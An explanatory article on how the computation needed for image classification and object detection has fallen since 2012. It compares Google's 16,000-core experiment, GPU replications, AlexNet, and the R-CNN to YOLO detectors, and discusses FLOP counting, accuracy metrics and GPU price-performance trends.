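# The falling compute cost of image recognition since 2012, and what it implies for AI progress

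## Image recognition and how its computing cost is counted

Image recognition is the part of computer vision in which a program identifies what a photograph or video frame shows. It is used in self-driving cars, cancer screening and security cameras. Since 2012, the best programs for the task have been neural networks trained on large numbers of example images. The amount of computation these networks need to reach a given accuracy has fallen steeply over that time. Because the field has public test results from 2010 and earlier, forecasters have also used this decline as evidence of how fast AI in general improves.

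Two systems illustrate the change. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, presented in 2012, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) at Google and Stanford trained a network for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Three and a half years after that paper was first posted, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, ran their detector YOLO at 45 video frames a second on one Nvidia Titan X, a gaming graphics card (GPU).

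Much of that contrast comes from differences in what was measured rather than in efficiency. The three days on 16,000 cores were spent training a network, whereas 45 frames a second is the speed of a network that had already been trained. The first stage of training YOLO took about a week. The tasks also differed. Le and colleagues trained their network on unlabelled YouTube frames to find out whether a face detector would emerge without anyone pointing out faces, while YOLO drew boxes around 20 kinds of object that people had marked in its training pictures. Dividing 16,000 cores by one card therefore compares unlike things, and a meaningful ratio requires knowing what each figure counts.

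### Networks, training and inference

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes the colour values of the pixels, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each category, such as "tabby cat" or "screwdriver".

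Most image networks use convolution to reduce their number of parameters. A convolutional layer has small filters, often only 3 by 3 points in size, and applies the same filters at every position in the image, so an edge or a patch of fur produces the same response wherever it lies. This reuse does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. For example, a layer might have 64 filters of 3 by 3 points and work on a grid of 56 by 56 points with 64 values at each. By the formulas in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, this layer has about 37,000 parameters and performs about 231 million operations per image. If every grid point had its own filters, the layer would perform the same number of operations but have 116 million parameters. Le and colleagues used separate filters for each position, which is one reason their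 network had a billion parameters. A parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation an image network needs.

Training sets the parameters. The computer runs an example image forward through the layers and compares the scores with the right answer. It then works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole collection of images, usually many times. Le and colleagues had no right answers to compare with, so they trained their network to reconstruct its own input. Inference runs the finished network on a new image, which takes one forward pass and doesn't change the parameters.

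Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so each image takes about three times as much in training as at inference. Training requires so much computation because it repeats this work many times. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) describes Darknet-19, a classifier that performs 5.58 billion operations per image and was trained with 160 passes through a collection of more than a million images. If the collection is rounded to a million, training took as much arithmetic as 480 million forward passes. A single camera at 30 frames a second would need about six months to use that much at inference, but a network running on thousands of cameras would soon use more arithmetic for inference than for training.

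### Counting operations

Computing cost is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second. Many computer-vision papers confuse the two by writing "FLOPS" when they mean an amount, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). Counting methods also differ. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, and some authors count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts two, as chip makers do in their specifications. Correct counts for the same network can therefore differ by a factor of two.

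When nobody has counted the operations in a training run directly, one can work them out from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in practice. It stays well below 100% because the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because few calculations divide evenly among all the units. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs today.

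AlexNet, the network with which a team from the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest, makes a convenient example. Its makers trained it on two GTX 580 cards for between five and six days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* assumes a utilisation of 33% for GPUs where nothing better is available, and Epoch AI puts the average peak speed of the GPUs in that year's papers at 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Five and a half days are 475,200 seconds, so:

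2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 475,200 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Utilisation is the least certain part of the calculation. In its own experiments with convolutional networks on single GPUs, Epoch AI found utilisation of 30% to 75%, which would put AlexNet's training compute between 4.5 × 10¹⁷ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Such an estimate is precise enough to establish a tenfold change, but not to show whether a method improved by 30%.

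Utilisation also explains why a reduction in operations may not bring an equal reduction in running time. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, timed two classifiers of nearly equal accuracy on the same Titan X. Their own Darknet-53 performs 18.7 billion operations per image and processed 78 images a second; ResNet-152, an older and much deeper network, performs 29.4 billion and processed 37. ResNet-152 therefore needs 1.6 times as many operations as Darknet-53 but takes 2.1 times as long. The card's peak is 6 trillion FLOP/s, according to *TensorFlow* (2016), Google's description of its machine-learning software, so Darknet-53 used about 24% of the peak and ResNet-152 about 18%. Redmon and Farhadi attribute ResNet's lower utilisation to its number of layers.

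Neither FLOP counts nor running time is a reliable measure on its own. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a FLOP count leaves out memory access and communication between chips, and that running time depends so much on the exact hardware and software that comparisons across papers are "dubious at best".

### Scoring the answers

The amount of computing a program uses means little unless we also know how well the program performs. The standard test for classification, in which a program only has to name the main thing in a picture, comes from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet has 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories. The yearly contest that began in 2010 used a subset with 1,000 categories, and ImageNet scores nearly always refer to this subset.

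Each picture in the classification test has one correct label, although it may show several things. The usual measure allows for this. Under the top-5 rule, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes it, an answer is correct if the true label is among the model's five most confident guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. Darknet-19 scores 72.9% by the top-1 rule and 91.2% by the top-5 rule. When Redmon and Farhadi tuned the same network on images with twice the width and height, its top-5 score rose by 2.1 percentage points to 93.3%. The larger images have four times as many pixels, so they need about four times as much arithmetic. Any statement about the compute needed to recognise images has to specify both the accuracy and the test. Le and colleagues, for example, reported 15.8% accuracy on ImageNet, but with 22,000 categories, where random guessing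 gets less than 0.005%.

Detection is a harder task. The program has to find every object of the listed kinds, draw a box around each and name it. Missed objects, duplicate boxes and boxes around nothing count as errors. Scoring starts with box overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area the predicted box shares with the hand-drawn one, divided by the area the two cover together. Identical boxes score 1. A box of the right size shifted left by a third of its width scores 0.5. To score 0.95, the same box could be off by only 2.6% of its width, which is two or three pixels on an object 100 pixels wide. An error of a given number of pixels lowers the score more when the object is small. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an object 10 pixels square inside a predicted box 20 pixels square, where the overlap is only 0.25 even though the error is about as large as a human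 annotator's average error.

Once an overlap threshold separates correct boxes from incorrect ones, the score depends on two fractions. Precision is the share of the program's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. The program gives each box a confidence value, and accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the precision averaged over a range of recall levels for one category. The mean over all categories is mean average precision, abbreviated as mAP or AP.

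Two versions of this score are widely used, and *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) sets out the steps of both. The older version, from the 20-category PASCAL VOC contest, samples precision at 11 recall levels and accepts any box with an overlap above 0.5. The newer version, from Microsoft's 80-category COCO dataset, samples precision at 101 recall levels, repeats the calculation at ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the results.

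A small example shows the difference. Suppose the test pictures contain two dogs and a detector returns three boxes, in order of confidence: one dog with an overlap of 0.92, a patch of empty lawn, and the other dog with an overlap of 0.62. Under the VOC rule, both dogs count as found. Precision is 1 for the six recall levels up to one half and two thirds for the remaining five, which averages to 0.85. Under the COCO rule, the detector scores 0.83 at each of the three lowest overlap thresholds. At the next six, the second dog counts as a miss and the score drops to about 0.5. At 0.95, neither dog's box overlaps enough, so the score is zero. The average over the ten thresholds is 0.55.

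Real detectors show similar gaps. YOLOv2, the second version of YOLO, scores 78.6 on VOC's 2007 pictures, 44.0 on COCO's pictures with the single threshold of 0.5, and 21.6 on COCO with all ten thresholds. The first drop comes with different photographs and four times as many categories, while the second comes from the thresholds alone. The original YOLO scores 63.4 on VOC and YOLOv3, from 2018, scores 33.0 on COCO, so a reader who saw only those two numbers would conclude the detectors had got worse.

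The choice of score can change which detector ranks higher. YOLOv3 beats DSSD513 by 57.9 to 53.3 at the 0.5 threshold but loses by 33.0 to 33.2 on COCO's average. Redmon and Farhadi objected to the newer score, arguing that people can hardly see the difference between overlaps of 0.3 and 0.5, and that a wrong label is a much more obvious mistake than a slightly shifted box. They also admitted that they had been looking for a way to make their own result look good. Researchers have mostly settled on COCO's average because it distinguishes tight boxes from loose ones. For comparing costs over time, though, using the same score throughout matters more than which score is used.

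### Four quantities to keep apart

When someone reports that image recognition has become cheaper, the claim may concern any of four things.

1. The price of a FLOP. This falls when chips deliver more operations for the money, whatever program runs on them. Epoch AI puts the going rate for an hour on an H100, a recent Nvidia chip for data centres, at about $2.
2. The share of a chip's peak speed that a program uses. Better software can raise it on hardware that people already own. *TensorFlow* reports that a newer version of Nvidia's software library made several popular image networks two to four times as fast.
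3. The FLOP needed to train a network to a given accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 for networks that match AlexNet on ImageNet.
4. The FLOP, or the time, needed per image at inference. VGG-16, a popular classifier of the mid-2010s, performs 30.69 billion operations per image for a top-5 accuracy of 90.0%; Darknet-19 does slightly better with 5.58 billion.

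The cost of a training run depends on the price of a FLOP, the hardware's utilisation and the number of operations the method needs. If the price halves, utilisation doubles from 20% to 40% and a better method needs a fifth of the operations, the cost falls 20-fold, though the method itself improved only fivefold. The cost per image at inference can change separately from the training cost. A company that expects to process billions of images may train a small network for much longer than usual, which raises the training cost but makes each image cheaper to process.

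## From 16,000 processor cores to a few graphics cards

A year after Google's 16,000-core experiment, a group from Stanford and Nvidia repeated it on three machines with four graphics cards each. They kept the training method almost unchanged, so comparing the two runs gives a fairly good measure of the savings from better hardware and better use of it. AlexNet needed only two cards, but it was a different kind of network that learned a different task.

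### The 1,000-machine experiment

Le and colleagues took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Their network had nine layers, which repeated three steps three times: filtering, pooling (combining neighbouring responses so that small shifts in the image matter less) and contrast normalisation (evening out local contrast). With separate filters for every position, it had a billion parameters, compared with around 10 million in other large networks of the time.

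Google used ordinary processors (CPUs) mainly because of memory. A billion parameters in the usual 32-bit format take up 4 gigabytes. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, describes DistBelief, the software that ran the experiment, and notes that GPUs typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and offered little speed-up when a network didn't fit.

DistBelief split each copy of Le and colleagues' network by image region across 169 machines with 16 cores each. Each machine computed the responses for its region and exchanged values with other machines as needed. Five copies ran in parallel on different portions of the data and sent their parameter changes to central servers, which held the current values. The copies didn't wait for each other, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. Together they used 845 machines, or 13,520 cores. Some of these cores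 only read data or sent it to other machines.

Spreading a network this widely leaves much of the hardware idle, usually because many machines have to wait for the slowest one to finish a step. Dean and colleagues found that a similar image network with 1.7 billion parameters trained just over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine contributed about 15% of what it could do alone. A much smaller speech-recognition network ran 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one, and adding more made it slower. But Dean and colleagues wanted the shortest training time regardless of resources, and the cluster trained the speech network to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a single GPU took.

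After three days of training, Le and colleagues tested the image network on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. They looked for the single neuron (one of the values that a layer computes) that best separated faces from everything else. It classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. Answering "no face" every time scores 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training images scored 74.0%. When they trained the network without the images in which a standard program found a face, the best neuron's score dropped to 72.5%, which suggests that the network had learned from the faces. Other neurons reached about 75% for cats and 77% for human bodies. Le and colleagues used the test pictures to pick the neuron and its threshold, which raises these scores somewhat, but they chose the simple filters in the same way.

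The ImageNet score of 15.8% came from a separate, larger training run with labelled images. According to the conference version of the paper, this run used 2,000 machines for one week, or 14,000 machine-days, compared with 3,000 for the face detector. That version gives the number of categories as about 20,000, which Le and colleagues changed to 22,000 in their July 2012 revision without changing the accuracy. The best earlier result they knew of was 9.3%. Their network reached 13.6% without the training on unlabelled images, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that stage.

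### The same method on twelve GPUs

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues trained the same nine-layer design, again with separate filters for each position, on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Their version had 1.8 billion parameters. Three servers with four Nvidia GTX 680 cards each could train a network of this scale in a couple of days.

Coates and colleagues had to solve two problems, and the first was slow communication between machines. A GPU could compute the changes to 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying those parameters, about a gigabyte of data, to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. They therefore connected their servers with Infiniband, a type of network common in supercomputers. Its links carried up to 56 billion bits a second, enough in principle to copy the gigabyte in about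 0.14 seconds. They also reduced the amount of data the GPUs had to send. Each GPU kept the filters for its own part of the image, all of them worked on the same batch of 96 images, and they exchanged only the values that a neighbouring part needed.

The other problem was keeping the GPUs busy. A GPU is fastest at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers (matrices), because it can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Separate local filters produce a matrix of mostly zeros, since each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image. The group's first program for this calculation ran at only 300 billion FLOP/s.

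They then changed the network slightly, grouping the neurons into blocks so that all the neurons in a block shared the same patch, instead of each having a slightly different one. The filters in a block form a small dense matrix, which the GPU can multiply by the matching patches of all 96 images at once. This tripled the speed of the same calculation on the same hardware, to 885 billion FLOP/s, not far below the 1,080 billion that a standard routine reached on ordinary dense matrices.

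The best neurons in the finished network scored 88.2% on faces, 80.2% on upper bodies and 73.0% on cats, where guessing gets 64.7%. Google's network had done worse on faces and bodies and slightly better on cats. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Coates and colleagues used different test pictures and somewhat larger filters, and they trained the three rounds of layers one after another while Google trained them together. They also tried training everything together, but this didn't improve the results.

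Coates and colleagues also trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters on all 16 of their servers. Training took about three days on 64 GPUs, roughly eight times as many GPU-days as the smaller network. The larger network did worse in every category, scoring 86.5% on faces, 74.5% on bodies and 69.4% on cats, and extra tuning helped only slightly. Increasing size alone did not improve accuracy here, although other gains in AI do appear only at large scale.

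### Two cards for AlexNet

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton changed the method. Their network, AlexNet, used convolution, which kept it to 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, making about 90 passes through the pictures in five to six days on two graphics cards.

The earlier estimate of AlexNet's training compute started from the hardware. One can check it by counting operations. OpenAI puts a forward pass at 0.75 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone:

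1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes × 0.75 × 10⁹ pairs × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, and the difference comes from rounding. The two methods agree well.

AlexNet needed so little hardware because convolution reduced the memory and communication it required. It still does nearly as much arithmetic per image as Google's network. AlexNet uses each parameter about 12 times on average, for a total of 1.5 billion operations in a forward pass, while a network with a billion separate parameters uses each about once, for a total of 2 billion. AlexNet's parameters take up only 240 megabytes, but the whole network, including the intermediate values stored during training, was too big for one 3-gigabyte card. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore put half of it on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

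They also ended each neuron's calculation with a simpler function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values alone. In a test, a small network with this function needed about a sixth as many training steps to reach a given error.

AlexNet was also much more accurate than Google's network. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, a slightly enlarged AlexNet classified 32.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 19.2% for Google's network. In the 2012 contest, a single AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 81.8%. The winning entry reached 84.7% by averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. The figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP covers only the single network, which later studies of efficiency use as their baseline.

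### How much of the drop was arithmetic

For the twelve GPUs, the amount of arithmetic has a fairly firm upper limit. Coates and colleagues say that a GTX 680 can perform about 1 trillion FLOP/s with well-optimised code. Two days are 172,800 seconds, so:

12 × 10¹² × 172,800 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The true figure must be lower, because the cards sometimes had to wait for data.

Estimating the Google cluster's computing capacity requires assuming a core speed, since Le and colleagues don't name their processors. If each core ran at 2.5 billion cycles a second and could perform eight operations per cycle, which was typical of servers a few years old in 2012, its peak speed was 20 billion FLOP/s, or 320 trillion for all 16,000 cores. Over three days, the cluster could in theory have performed 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newest server chips in 2012 could do twice as many operations per cycle, so the estimate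 would double if the cluster used them.

A fair comparison also needs the GPUs' theoretical peak, which is higher than the speed good code reaches. Parrish reports in *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain* that the twelve-GPU system had 18,432 arithmetic units, or 1,536 per card. If each unit performs one multiplication and one addition per cycle at about a billion cycles a second, a card peaks at 3.1 trillion FLOP/s and twelve cards at 37 trillion. The speed of 1 trillion FLOP/s is therefore about a third of a card's peak.

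| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues | Krizhevsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GTX 680 cards | 2 GTX 580 cards |
| Running time | 3 days | about 2 days | 5 to 6 days |
| Parameters | 1 billion, separate | 1.8 billion, separate | 60 million, mostly reused across the image |
| Theoretical peak (trillion FLOP/s) | about 320 | about 37 | 3.2 |
| Peak × running time (FLOP) | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
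| Arithmetic performed (FLOP) | perhaps 2 × 10¹⁸ | at most 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |

The number of machines fell 333-fold, from 1,000 to 3. Most of this came from denser hardware, since on these assumptions a server with four GPUs had 38 times the peak speed of one of Google's machines. The remaining factor of about nine came from the GPU system's lower total peak speed. The GPU run also took two days instead of three, so its theoretical capacity (peak speed multiplied by time) was 13 times lower. The GPU system must therefore have used a larger share of its capacity, done less arithmetic, or both.

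Utilisation alone could explain the difference. OpenAI assumes that CPUs typically sustain 17% of their peak performance. At that rate, the 13,520 cores that ran copies of the network would have performed 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP over three days, about six times the upper limit for the GPUs. But 17% is probably too high for a network spread over 169 machines. If each machine also lost as much speed as in Dean and colleagues' test on 81 machines, the total would fall to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost the same as the GPU limit.

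Counting the operations also suggests that the arithmetic fell little, if at all. A parameter that serves only one position takes part in one multiplication and one addition per image in the forward pass, or about six operations once the backward pass is included. One pass through 10 million images therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for Google's billion parameters and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for Coates and colleagues' 1.8 billion. Reconstructing the input may add to both counts, but not tenfold. Since the GPU version needed more arithmetic per pass, Google's run could have needed much more in total only if it made many more passes. Le and colleagues don't report the number of passes, but even ten would have used less than 1% of the cluster's theoretical capacity.

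The drop from 1,000 machines to 3 came almost entirely from packing more arithmetic units into each machine and keeping them busier, so we can learn very little from it about how fast the methods were improving. AlexNet used about a quarter of the upper limit on the twelve GPUs' compute, but this isn't a fourfold efficiency gain, because AlexNet learned a different task, using labelled data.

### What the hardware cost, and the trend since

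The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and the GPU system at around $20,000. The second figure is too low for the full cluster of 16 servers that the article describes. SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb* gives the price of a GTX 680 as more than $400, so the cluster's 64 cards alone would have cost over $25,000. The figure makes more sense for the three-server version, whose 12 cards cost about $5,000. According to Parrish, Jensen Huang claimed a hundredfold saving in both cost and energy, but as Nvidia's chief executive he had a commercial interest in promoting the cards.

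If the Register's prices are right, the GPU system was 50 times cheaper. By the estimates above, it provided about six times as much peak speed per dollar and needed only about a ninth as much peak speed in total, which multiply to roughly 50.

Ordinary progress in GPUs takes much longer to produce a saving of that size. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a 50-fold improvement takes about 14 years. Coates and colleagues achieved theirs within a year by switching to GPUs, which were already sold for gaming. A group that already trains on GPUs can't repeat that switch, so the saving shouldn't count as part of a continuing trend.

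Estimates of the continuing trend differ mainly in which chips and number formats they include. Epoch AI found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, though with only 26 GPU models this wasn't clearly different from the rate for all GPUs. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed alone grew 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses half as many bits per number as the 32-bit standard. Rahman counts the gains from tensor cores, units that Nvidia added specifically to multiply matrices, as an additional improvement.

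Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, include the tensor cores and leave out chips that few people use for AI. They find that speed doubled in less time, every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit. But release prices also doubled about every five years. Dividing the 32-bit trend by the price trend gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years for speed per dollar, which matches Epoch AI's result for all GPUs.

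Recent progress has been somewhat faster. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate adjusts for number format, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't count as an improvement. Nearly all the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. One Blackwell chip, the GB300, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. If performance per dollar improved at the older rate from 2012 to 2016, a dollar bought very roughly a hundred times as much peak arithmetic in 2025 as in 2012.

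The practical gain depends on how much of that peak programs can use, and this has become harder because memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can fetch data from memory doubled only about every 3.3 or 3.4 years. Over a decade, it rose about eightfold, while 32-bit arithmetic became more than 60 times as fast. To keep the newer chip equally busy, a program has to do about eight times as much arithmetic with each number it fetches, so techniques like Coates and colleagues' shared blocks are more important than they were in 2013.

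## How object detection came to run in real time on one GPU

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, a detector that scored 53.7 on the VOC 2010 test, compared with 40.4 for the best earlier system. R-CNN took 13 seconds per picture on a GPU, while YOLO, released 19 months later, took about 22 milliseconds. If GPU speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grew only about 1.5-fold in that time. Most of the speedup came from removing calculations that R-CNN repeated or didn't need, and some came from accepting lower accuracy.

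### Removing repeated work

R-CNN turned an image classifier into a detector by running it on many pieces of the same picture. An older program called selective search first merged similar neighbouring patches into about 2,000 candidate regions, called region proposals. R-CNN stretched or squeezed each region to 227 by 227 pixels and passed it through a network with AlexNet's design. Simple classifiers, one per category, scored the network's output, and a final step deleted duplicate boxes around the same object.

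Girshick and colleagues had considered sliding a window across the picture in regular steps instead. But the upper layers of their network moved in steps of 32 pixels, and each value there depended on an area 195 pixels wide, which made it hard to place boxes precisely. Running the network on each region separately avoided this problem but took a lot of computation. At AlexNet's 1.5 billion operations per pass, 2,000 regions take 3 trillion. Replacing AlexNet with VGG-16 raised the score on VOC 2007 from 58.5 to 66.0, but VGG-16 takes 30.69 billion operations per pass, which brought the total to about 61 trillion per picture. Most of this arithmetic was repeated on the same pixels because the regions overlap heavily.

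*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) removed the repetition by running the convolutional layers once over the whole picture, which produces a grid of values called a feature map. It then takes the part of the map that corresponds to each region, divides that part into 7 by 7 cells and keeps the largest values in each cell. Regions of any size therefore yield the same number of values. These go through the network's last layers, which are fully connected, meaning every input feeds into every output.

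An earlier system, SPPnet, already shared the convolutional pass between regions, but its training method couldn't adjust the convolutional layers. When Girshick froze those layers in Fast R-CNN to imitate SPPnet, the score fell from 66.9 to 61.4 with no change in speed. Fast R-CNN therefore improved on SPPnet mainly in accuracy.

Girshick timed R-CNN and Fast R-CNN on the same model of GPU, an Nvidia K40, with VGG-16 in both. Excluding selective search, R-CNN took 47 seconds per image and Fast R-CNN took 0.32 seconds. Fast R-CNN was therefore 146 times faster, and it was also slightly more accurate.

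By a rough count, most of the speedup over R-CNN comes from doing fewer operations. Fast R-CNN enlarges each picture until its shorter side is 600 pixels, which gives about nine times as many pixels as VGG-16 normally processes, so its one convolutional pass takes about 270 billion operations. The fully connected layers, with about 120 million parameters, still run once per region and add 480 billion. The total of 750 billion is about one-eightieth of R-CNN's 61 trillion. The remaining factor of 1.8 must have come from using the GPU more efficiently.

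The fully connected layers now took nearly half the running time, so Girshick compressed them too. He replaced each of the two largest tables of parameters with the product of two thinner tables, cutting the number of parameters from 120 million to about 32 million. This reduced the running time to 0.22 seconds and lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

By then, selective search had become the slowest step, taking about 1.5 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor. Including that step, R-CNN took about 48.5 seconds per picture and the uncompressed Fast R-CNN about 1.83 seconds, so the whole detector was 26 times faster, although the network alone was 146 times faster.

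*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced selective search with a small network that reuses the feature map. At each of the map's roughly 2,400 positions, the network evaluates nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes. For each box, it estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind and how to shift and resize it for a better fit. Removing overlapping boxes reduces the roughly 20,000 candidates to about 2,000, and the best 300 go on to the final layers. Applying the small network's 2.4 million parameters at every position takes about 12 billion operations, less than 5% of the number in the main convolutional pass.

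On a K40, the time for proposals fell from 1,510 to 10 milliseconds. The time for the final layers fell from 174 to 47 milliseconds because they processed 300 regions instead of 2,000. The total fell from 1,830 to 198 milliseconds, and the score rose from 66.9 to 69.9 with the same training images.

This ninefold gain overstates the improvement in method, because selective search ran on a CPU and its replacement on a GPU. Ren and colleagues call such comparisons inequitable. They also mention EdgeBoxes, another CPU proposal program, which took 0.2 seconds per image. In their test with a smaller network, it gave almost the same accuracy as selective search (58.6 against 58.7). Fast R-CNN with EdgeBoxes would have taken about 520 milliseconds, so Faster R-CNN was about 2.6 times as fast as the best available alternative.

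From R-CNN to Faster R-CNN, the time per picture fell about 245-fold on the same GPU model and with the same underlying classifier, while accuracy improved. Few comparisons in this field hold so much constant. But most of the gain came from eliminating R-CNN's wasteful 2,000 passes through the network per picture, which was a one-time saving, like the switch from CPUs to GPUs.

### One pass for the whole picture

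Faster R-CNN still worked in two stages, first finding regions and then classifying each one. Redmon and colleagues removed the second stage in YOLO, which resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and runs one network over it. The network has 24 convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it predicts all the boxes at once.

To read the output, YOLO divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains the centre of an object has the job of detecting it. Each cell produces two boxes, and each box consists of five numbers: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. The confidence estimates both whether the box contains an object and how well it fits. Each cell also produces 20 probabilities, one for each VOC category, which its two boxes share. The full output therefore contains

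7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 20) = 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 numbers,

which describe 98 boxes. Multiplying a box's confidence by a category's probability gives the box's score for that category. If a box has a confidence of 0.8 and its cell gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the box scores 0.72 as a dog.

YOLO can predict several good boxes for an object that is large or near the border between cells. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box in a category, deletes other boxes in that category that overlap it too much, and repeats with the boxes that remain. This adds only 2 to 3 points to YOLO's score because the grid already limits duplicates. R-CNN depended on it much more because it used 2,000 overlapping regions.

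Real-time detection, usually defined as at least 30 frames a second, existed before YOLO. A GPU version of deformable part models, the leading method before R-CNN, had scored 26.1 on VOC 2007 at 30 frames a second and 16.0 at 100. YOLO made real-time detection more accurate, more than doubling the higher score to 63.4.

### How much accuracy the speed cost

The table lists the speeds and VOC 2007 scores that the three research groups reported. "07" means training on the VOC 2007 pictures, and "07+12" means also training on the VOC 2012 pictures, which raises scores by about three points.

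| Detector and network | Speed | mAP | Training pictures | GPU | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN, VGG-16 | 47 s per image, without proposals | 66.0 | 07 | K40 | Girshick |
| Fast R-CNN, VGG-16 | 0.32 s per image, without proposals | 66.9 | 07 | K40 | Girshick |
| Fast R-CNN, VGG-16 | 1.83 s per image | 70.0 | 07+12 | K40 | Ren and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 0.198 s per image (5 frames/s) | 73.2 | 07+12 | K40 | Ren and colleagues |
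| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 7 frames/s | 73.2 | 07+12 | not named | Redmon and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN, ZF (a smaller network) | 18 frames/s | 62.1 | 07+12 | not named | Redmon and colleagues |
| YOLO, VGG-16 | 21 frames/s | 66.4 | 07+12 | not named | Redmon and colleagues |
| YOLO | 45 frames/s | 63.4 | 07+12 | Titan X | Redmon and colleagues |
| Fast YOLO (9 convolutional layers) | 155 frames/s | 52.7 | 07+12 | Titan X | Redmon and colleagues |

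YOLO was 6.4 times as fast as the best Faster R-CNN but scored 9.8 points lower. Switching from Faster R-CNN to a version of YOLO with the same classifier, VGG-16, tripled the speed and lowered the score by 6.8 points. Replacing VGG-16 with YOLO's own lighter network then doubled the speed and lowered the score by another 3 points.

Even the tripling in speed came partly from using smaller images. A typical VOC image has about 443,000 pixels after Faster R-CNN enlarges it, compared with about 201,000 in YOLO's 448-by-448 input. If the VGG-16 version of YOLO also used 448-by-448 input, its convolutional layers processed about 45% as many pixels as Faster R-CNN's. Scaling Ren and colleagues' timing by that ratio cuts the convolutional pass from 141 to about 64 milliseconds. Removing the proposals and the final layers saves another 57 milliseconds. The result would be about three times as fast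 as Faster R-CNN, as Redmon and colleagues found, and more than half of the saved time would come from the lower resolution.

The comparison with the smaller Faster R-CNN is a better measure of efficiency because the two detectors are about equally accurate. YOLO scored 1.3 points higher and ran 2.5 times as fast, so its single-pass design did improve efficiency, but by less than a factor of 6.4.

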